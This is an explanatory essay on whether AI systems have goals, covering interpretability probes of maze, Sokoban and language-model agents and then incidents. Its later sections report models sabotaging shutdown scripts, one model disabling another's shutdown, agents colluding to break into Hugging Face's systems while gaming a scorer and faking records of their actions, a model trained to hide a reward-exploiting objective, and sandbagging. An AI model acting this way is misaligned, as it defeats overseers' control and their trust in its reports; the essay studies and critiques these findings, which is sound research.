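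Suppose a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. If a researcher can work out the battery level from the activations, they contain that information, and if changing those activations changes where the robot drives, the network uses it. But the robot may still only be taking the battery level into account while trying to clean the floor. Evidence of a goal would be a part of the network that determines which state the robot works toward. Changing that part would make the robot work toward a different state by any available route.

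Behaviour alone can't distinguish the last two. For example, a thermostat turns on the heater if you cool its thermometer or turn up its dial, but only turning the dial changes its goal.

### How to read and change activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network many times, saves the activations along with the right answer each time (say, whether the battery was low or high), and trains the probe to predict the answer. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*, which gives each possible answer k a score:

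score of k = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of weights for answer k. For each answer, the probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. If g is (2, 1), the weights for "low" are (1, −1) and the weights for "high" are (−0.5, 1), then "low" scores 1, "high" scores 0, and the probe picks "low".

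If a probe is a large classifier, it might itself learn to plan a route to the dock from a picture of the room, even if the network never plans anything. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the network's input. Even with these precautions, a probe may find information that the network doesn't use, which Candia-Rivera would call telemetry.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing activations partway through the computation and letting the network finish. They can set the activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from a different input (*patching*), or add a probe's weights to them. In the example, adding the weights for "low" turns (2, 1) into (3, 0), which raises the score for "low" to 3 and lowers the score for "high" to −1.5. If the robot then heads for its dock, the network probably uses what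 the probe reads. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction is a useful control, because any large enough change may disrupt the network.

### A maze network and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a few squares of the maze's top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Training had not separated the two goals, just as Walter's hutch did not separate the lamp from the charger.

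In about 5,000 mazes, the network came to a fork where it had to choose between the path to the cheese and another path, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the network seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked.

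About halfway through the network, its 32,768 activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each laid out roughly like a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the network mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carry something else too.

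The researchers then raised a single activation at a spot they chose, and the network often headed for that part of the maze. Redirecting it was harder when the spot was far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal that a researcher can redirect. But the channels may only encode where the cheese is, in which case the edit made the network detect cheese that wasn't there and left its goal unchanged. The network sometimes didn't go to the planted signal, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese, so a signal in these channels does not mean that the network is pursuing the location it marks.

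Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, the network mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the same difference did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese. If the difference represented how much the network wanted cheese, adding it should have had some effect, unless the wanting was already at its maximum. An edit would more clearly change the goal if it made the network seek some other object while the 11 channels still marked the cheese correctly.

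### Plans in Sokoban networks

Much better evidence about plans comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied networks of the same design, which learned the game from reward alone and had no built-in model of what each move does. Each network passes the board through three layers three times before every move.

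Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, it must evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and the plans must influence its moves. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its square in one layer, and it performed far better than a probe given the board itself.

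The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed in the first few moves, apparently after the network had detected that they were blocked. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves at the start, the arrows predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy.

To test whether the arrows mattered, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations by adding the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of about the same size succeeded in 28% and 4% of trials. The box edits worked less well in the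 first layer, succeeding in 56% of trials, compared with 32% for random changes.

Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if the player still solved the level. Successful edits therefore changed the route but not the outcome, which is the plasticity that Nagel expected of a goal-directed system. This is also a sign that the researchers had edited the plan and not the goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read such plans without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned paths. For instance, a high value at some square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box right from there. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain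 the difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The researchers also traced much of how the network builds a plan. Some of its connections start a path beside each box and each target. Others extend the path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, and turn only when the way ahead is blocked. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase the steps that led there, so another route can replace it. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. To test this account, the researchers made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. A network that had trained only on 10-by-10 boards could then solve a 40-by-40 level.

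They also edited various activations to make the player choose a different move:

| What the researchers edited | What it represents | How often the edit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | The next move | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the player's square | The next move | 98.9% |
| Box-path channels | Planned pushes | 86.3% |
| Player-path channels | Planned steps | 53.2% |
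| A probe's direction for boxes | Planned pushes | 82.5% |
| A probe's direction for the player | Planned steps | 20.7% |

Editing the network's next move worked best but is the weakest evidence of a goal, because it changes what the player does without showing where the player was heading. The box-path edits are more informative despite their lower score. The player-path channels probably scored low because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

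The network's goal is harder to locate. A few channels mark the targets, but a false mark there would again be like cooling the thermometer: it would change the network's information about where the targets are, not its goal. The network seems to push boxes onto targets, rather than away from them, because of the connections that grow paths backward from each target. If so, its goal is fixed in those connections, like the tortoise's preference for light, and a researcher could not give it a different goal by changing an activation. The plan is a better candidate for the kind of inner state that Woodfield's defenders want, since it represents boxes arriving at targets and helps bring that about.

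### A language model on a grid

These networks each played one game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights. The researchers drew grids as text, with one symbol per square, and told the model to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and in layout from open floor to dense mazes. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

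The agent chose the best move less often in larger and denser grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the finish, made no significant difference, so its success didn't depend on a bias toward one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached G.

But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes to G passed a key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their instructions may have contributed to this, since they explained how keys work and stressed that the model must get the key before opening a door. An observer without the instructions could reasonably list "collect the key" as a second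 goal.

The researchers then tried to decode the model's representation of the grid. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and gave them to a probe along with the coordinates of a square. The probe then predicted what was in the square. A probe with a hidden layer, which can combine its inputs in more complicated ways than a linear probe, was right about 70% of the time. In 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

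They conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. This doesn't quite follow, because the linear probe took the coordinates as two extra numbers to weight and add. For any one grid, such a probe can only divide the squares into a few solid blocks, one for each type of square, so it could not have reproduced scattered walls however the model stored them.

The resulting map usually marked several squares around the true G as the goal, and it showed the walls poorly. Its best guess for the goal was still less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

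Meanwhile, the model's next move became easier to read. Another probe had to predict the next ten moves at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. It predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. For five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. The probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases using these activations, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a rather weak baseline, because moves in a maze often repeat and a rule like "keep going the same way" would also beat it. But making the probe larger did not consistently improve its predictions, which is some evidence that it was reading a plan and not solving the maze itself.

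### Whether the model acts on its map

It is hard to separate a weak goal from a lack of ability using behavioural measures alone, but a decoded map could help. A model that takes an efficient route to G on an inaccurate internal map will make mistakes in the real grid, but those moves will be optimal on its map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, with averages ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in fairly open ones. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

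The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some mistakes would count as optimal on a blurred map by chance. The 57.9% has to be compared with that chance rate rather than zero.

The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at 86.9% on average. The published figures imply that in 7-by-7 grids, about 1 move in 100 was optimal only on the decoded map, while 8 or 9 were optimal only in the real grid. In 15-by-15 grids, both figures were about 13 in 100. If the model were acting on the decoded map, its moves should have fit that map clearly more often than the real grid whenever the two disagreed.

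The researchers attributed part of the problem to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions for the model and for G, the decoded map explained more moves than the real grid did. But every extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, so the score would have risen even if the map had been uninformative.

Patching is a more direct test. The researchers took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in where the model or G was and called for different moves. They copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it when the researchers did so at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same.

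We can learn little from the patches that worked. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid's symbols is nearly the same as giving it the other grid as input, and a patch that replaces everything just before the model answers nearly amounts to supplying the other answer. Neither isolates a map, let alone a goal. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers, and they state that the causal link between what they decoded and what the model does remains unproven. The study therefore provides good evidence that the model's activations carry a rough map and a short plan, but little evidence that the model relies on the copy of the map that the probe decodes.

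Even a proven link would not show that the model represents a goal, since the position of G is a fact about the grid. The researchers gave the model the same goal in every prompt. A better experiment would keep the grid fixed and change the instruction, for example by telling the model to reach the key or to stay as far as possible from G. The map should then stay the same, while whatever represents the goal should change. A researcher could copy the part that changed under the key instruction into a run with the original instruction and see whether the model heads for the key.

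### Beliefs, desires and the same sentence

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, named this kind of project in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or suspecting that something is the case, or wanting it to be. An ideal method would log what a system believes and wants at each moment.

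An attitude consists of a proposition and a way of holding it. "The robot is at the dock" could be something a robot believes, wants, or merely considers, and a probe trained to detect the proposition may respond to all three. To tell them apart, one has to see what happens when the proposition is false. If the robot's sensors show that it is in the corridor, a belief that it is at the dock should disappear, while a desire to be there should persist and make the robot drive to the dock. Kim and colleagues separated need from motivation in mice in much the same way.

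### Reading goal-directedness in general

One could also try to detect whether a system is goal-directed at all, without asking what its goal is. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that an agent has to look further ahead if only a few states are rewarding than if nearly all of them are. They compare how likely a policy would be under each kind of reward:

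G = P(policy | sparse rewards) / P(policy | dense rewards)

A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy estimates G. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from sparse rewards, G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

Xu and Rivera applied an analogous idea to language models. They trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems, some on every token in a text and others on one random token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their activations, and tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. The classifier gave the highest ratings to copies trained on one token, lower ratings to those trained on ten, and the lowest to those trained on all of them.

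The classifier evidently detects something real, but this probably has little to do with goals. A model that learns from one random word in each text gets a much noisier training signal, but that does not make it pursue a distant outcome. The classifier may be detecting the effects of the noise. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of the training process, and that nobody can check what it measures without an agreed set of goal-directed systems.

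One of Xu and Rivera's checks failed. In a simple taxi-driving game, they altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A classifier that read the policy's choices, not its activations, rated the altered policy about as goal-directed as the original. They question whether the definition behind this check was good, but an observer who watched the taxi would have trusted the score less.

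### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the whole approach of looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance.

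Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for the idea that different systems can have the same goal while having little in common internally. Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that goals are not directly encoded in networks. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse looking for cheese may know only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus whether or not she knows that they are the same.

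The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the classifiers failed to extract the information, not that the information was absent. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks called for different answers, the weights must contain the difference. Anyone could have found it by giving each network a few points to sort.

Raw weights are also unusually hard to compare between networks. The units in a hidden layer of ten can be rearranged in more than 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does, and each arrangement gives a different list of weights. The successful probes avoided this problem because they read activations from a single network, where each position in the list always refers to the same unit. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe could find a goal in the activations of one trained agent. Sorting points is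 also a poor example of a goal, because the networks took no actions and had no outcome to work toward.

A probe made for one network can't be expected to work on another. The Sokoban results only partly agree with this. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks that had started from different random weights, and found path channels and path-extending connections in all of them. But they had to use each network's behaviour to identify its path channels, by checking which channels predicted its moves.

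### Searching for a hidden objective

In nearly all these studies, the researchers knew what the system was supposed to pursue. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested the harder case, where the people looking for the goal don't know it in advance, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Its training texts described such flaws, for example that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and for not revealing its objective.

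The model went on to exploit flaws from the list that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. This is the best reason to say it has an objective, because the objective "do what the scorers like" predicts these new behaviours, while a collection of learned habits would give no reason to expect them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The experiment does not show how much the weights and the training data each contributed to the three teams' success. The training texts described the scoring flaws in plain English, so a team could have found the objective by searching them, without reading any activations.

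Ordinary probes would have been little help at the start, because training one requires examples labelled with the right answers, so someone has to think of the goal first. At least one of the successful teams used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features without labelled examples. People then work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it. This can suggest a goal that nobody had thought of, although a feature that responds to texts about scoring flaws may represent knowledge of the flaws rather than a wish to exploit them.

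Investigators did worse in a later contest. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked a team to distinguish models that deliberately did badly on tests from models that were simply less capable. The team could not do this reliably, even though it could examine the models' activations as well as their answers.

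## What tests and incidents show about the goals of AI agents

Most claims about what AI agents want come from someone seeing an agent do something alarming and naming a goal that would explain it, rather than from audits for hidden objectives or readings of activations. In two such cases, researchers who looked more closely found that another goal fitted better. In 2025, language models disabled a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. In 2026, hundreds of agents attacked a company's systems during a test, which looked like an attempt to steal the answers.

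### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes the first shutdown tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers gave a model a set of simple maths problems in a computer environment where it could run commands and edit files. Partway through, the model received a warning that the machine would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on.

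OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. After Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

A model that resists shutdown might be trying to stay running, finish the problems, or get a good mark from whoever checks the answers. The test does not separate these goals, because a model can't achieve any of them once it is switched off.

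Schlatter and colleagues tested survival as one possible explanation by changing the wording. When they warned that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", every model they tested resisted shutdown more. When they wrote "the machine" instead of "yourself", o3 resisted less, but the others did not. The warning's effect is some evidence for a survival goal. However, the researchers thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional, and a model playing a character in danger would react in the same way. GPT-4o may have been playing such a character in the Sugarscape study.

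### Clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that this reasoning seemed to leave open which of two instructions took priority, solving the problems or allowing the shutdown. The researchers therefore made the priority clearer and ran 1,000 episodes with each version.

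| What the user's message said about shutdown | Episodes in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and the model should keep asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |

The 7% covers only the episodes in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. The other 93% did not necessarily involve sabotage, because a model that tried to submit its answers early, or looked through some files before complying, was also counted as failing to comply. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

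The third version also made two changes at once, stating the priority more clearly and telling Gemini to keep asking for problems. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The instruction to keep asking for problems corrected that mistake, so the clearer priority may not explain all of the improvement.

In 500 runs, the same instructions stopped o3 and o4-mini from avoiding shutdown. These results do not rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 episodes.

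In a control experiment, the researchers asked the models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers. All three complied every time. This resembles the devaluation experiments with rats, because staying on after submitting the answers no longer helped with the maths but would still have served a goal of survival. The comparison is imperfect, since shutting down was also the only instruction left to follow.

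Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for survival. It argues that the wording has too large an effect for this environment to measure such a preference. The results are compatible with a preference that gives way to any clear order. Palisade's warning increased resistance when the instructions left the priority open, while Google DeepMind's threat of replacement had no effect once the priority was explicit.

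### Palisade's reply and later tests

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the team's prompts.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports on a later Palisade study of thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over any other lowered the rate to 2%.

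Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general tendency to resist shutdown, partly because it comes from one task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. Codex-mini's results in the earlier tests suggest that Grok 4 was not the only exception. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the claim that models want to survive, since a model with that goal would have little reason to give it up when someone rephrased a sentence.

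A Palisade researcher replied online that the organisation had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and that both teams thought it came largely from a drive to complete the task. The researcher also argued that removing a behaviour with one prompt proves little, because a long enough search can find a prompt that removes or produces almost any behaviour. So it matters how hard people had to search, and Palisade found its first result on roughly the second thing it tried.

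The remaining dispute is about what to expect from future models. A critic of the Google DeepMind analysis pointed out that theorists had predicted that models would avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. The theorists' idea, called *instrumental convergence*, is that some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered that the tests support only a narrow version of this idea, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, and not the general version, in which training leads a model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because if a model resists shutdown in every task just to finish that task, an observer could easily conclude that its goal is to stay on.

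Another commenter suggested that the models act as if a hidden grader were watching, because much of their training consists of tasks that a program marks. The commenter rewrote Palisade's prompt as a scoring rule. A model earned points for the problems, but if a shutdown notice arrived, it could then earn points only for letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. Adding a warning like "you will never run again" produced at most two cases of avoidance per model. These results count against a strong survival drive, but they are not good evidence that the models were seeking points, because Google DeepMind's instructions didn't mention points and worked just as well.

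### Protecting another model

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a related test of newer models, run that year by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. They found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. Dawn Song, whose team ran the tests, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. In separate tests by a Google DeepMind team, scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompts left out such language.

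Neither explanation of Palisade's results fits this one easily, because Gemini was not the model facing shutdown and nothing in the prompt made finishing a task seem especially urgent. The 99.7% rate alone cannot show that Gemini acted out of loyalty. One would have to compare it with the rates for a model that had no such history and for an ordinary program that had been useful. Gemini might also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a character rescues a friend.

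### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Stealing answers had been the obvious explanation because some of the private data seemed likely to contain solutions to similar tests.

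The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete that way. Agents, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and, while doing so, noticed other agents running at the same time. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and worked together on ways to cheat.

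The best evidence for METR's judgement is that, within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. An agent that wanted only the flag could have submitted it and stopped. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. A genuine solution would still have been useful, but many agents were confident that none existed for their task.

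The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had not included this check, and the calculated flags would have passed. The attack is therefore hard to explain without the agents' false belief, just as a salmon's journey to a dried-up stream is hard to explain from the state of the stream. The agents' earlier work also fits METR's judgement, since they spent most of their effort before the attack on ways to deceive the scorer, such as altering the target programs or the records of their own actions.

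METR's other main evidence is what the agents wrote. It used AI agents to read the reasoning of 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour and to tag each one's apparent motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
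| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several tags, and at least 86 must have had both of the first two, so the tags do little to separate an interest in the scorer from an interest in answers. When the AI analyst had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to distinguish, since an agent might want another run's record for reasons other than getting that run's solution.

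METR was not very sure of this conclusion. It wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and it had no time to inspect the tags carefully. It had delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

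The evidence from the 100 agents is also not independent, because nearly all the agents in the incident were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and they read one another's messages. A motive that one influential agent wrote down could have spread to many others. Some agents had no clear motive. One of these, which became a leading coordinator of the attack, wrote little about its motive beyond hoping that the data would contain something useful.

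Researchers could test METR's explanation further by telling a new group of agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right, most agents should submit the calculated flag and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The agents presumably tried to understand the scorer in order to pass the test, but some volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own run fail, so that others could learn from the result. A few called this altruistic in their reasoning. Many had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would reject them anyway. They may also have been following a habit from training, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Whatever the reason, their willingness to end their own runs early is evidence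 against a drive to survive.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many of METR's conclusions depend on the agents' *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. Researchers often treat this text as a view of the process that produced the answer, although it is output, just as the answer is. There is some basis for this, because a model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so the text can affect what the model does next. But the network also does a great deal of computation that never appears in the text.

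*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a hint, such as the answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hint often changed a model's answer, but the reasoning acknowledged it in only 20% to 30% of cases. A motive can therefore affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning. Some researchers take such omissions as attempts to deceive, but Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often to expect them from a model that is hiding nothing. They also cite a study in which models seem to have learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning after developers monitored it to prevent cheating.

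Models can also give wrong reasons for their behaviour. OpenAI did not let Palisade see its models' chains of thought, so Schlatter and colleagues asked the models afterwards why they had resisted shutdown. Many answered that the instruction to allow shutdown had come from the user, and that the developer's instructions took priority. Palisade then moved the instruction into the developer's message. Resistance should have fallen if the explanation was correct, but it rose. Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably made up the explanation afterwards.

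The Google DeepMind team used Gemini's reasoning more cautiously, as a source of hypotheses. In 33% of the episodes in which Gemini did not comply at once, its reasoning raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer such episodes after a warning, but the question came up in 89% of them. This suggested that Gemini did not know what the user wanted. The team's evidence for that hypothesis was that Gemini's behaviour changed as predicted when they changed the instructions.

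METR had the raw reasoning but could not run such a test on the main model. The agents' behaviour gives some grounds for trusting what they wrote. They put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small fakes. Yet they did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. If so, the agents probably did not write about the scorer to mislead anyone, but they may still have left out other motives.

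### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that developers would reject, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers remembered such successes but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted him. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. A simpler explanation than language was that he kept signing until he got what he wanted.

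The paper finds the same reliance on anecdote in research on AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. The story usually leaves out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

Missing controls are a second weakness. In one study, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics after researchers told it to. They presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities, but the model may have been just following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although an ordinary mistake would look the same.

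Summerfield and colleagues also think that menacing stories and loaded words make results seem more significant than they are. They suggest replacing the shutdown test with a harmless conflict, where nobody would call a model dangerous for wavering. Researchers would tell the model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better.

This control would be useful, but it leaves out the most striking part of Palisade's result, that models tampered with a script to remove an obstacle. A closer control would use a script that deletes the remaining maths problems but leaves the model running. If models tampered with that script just as often, it would suggest that the threat of shutdown itself made no difference to their behaviour.

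The paper responds to the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. It argues that without repetition, nobody can tell a lasting tendency from an accident, just as one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player cheats. It also rejects the argument that such high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, because the importance of an outcome should not affect how likely people judge it to be. The paper concedes that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, since AI models improve every few months, and that researchers may sometimes have good reason to publish before they have run every control.

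The Hugging Face incident avoids some of these criticisms. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents, and their instructions limited them to the specified weakness. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope and took part anyway. METR also counted behaviour across about 1,300 transcripts rather than relying on a few striking quotations. But an incident has no control group, and words such as "altruism" and "sacrifice" are as easy to overinterpret as "water bird" was.

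### What a behavioural scale leaves out

Standard scales can replace anecdotes with numbers. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey tests of what they call agenticness. One of the five dimensions of agenticness is goal-directed behaviour, which they define as an agent's ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. That definition combines having a goal with being good at reaching it.

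Many such measures also require someone to choose the goal before scoring. One index in the survey gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. When o3 rewrites the shutdown script, it could earn +1 if the chosen goal is to finish the maths and −1 if the chosen goal is to do what the user wants, so the score is not evidence of which goal o3 has.

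The same limit applies to the Functional Intentionality Test, a behavioural scale from 2026. Such a scale can distinguish a model that has the goal of staying switched on from one playing a character with that goal only if the test includes a situation in which the two would act differently.

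## Selection, training and self-maintenance as evidence of a goal

When no test separates two goals, a researcher can still examine how the system came to behave as it does. Natural selection may have preserved a circuit because it helped animals find food, or a developer may have rewarded a network each time it reached a charger. Either history is some reason to think that the system has the goal of obtaining energy. The weak point in this inference is that the system may pursue something other than what selection or training favoured.

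### Functions from selection

Larry Wright, who distinguished goals from functions, proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also thump, but thumping doesn't explain why animals have them, so it isn't their function.

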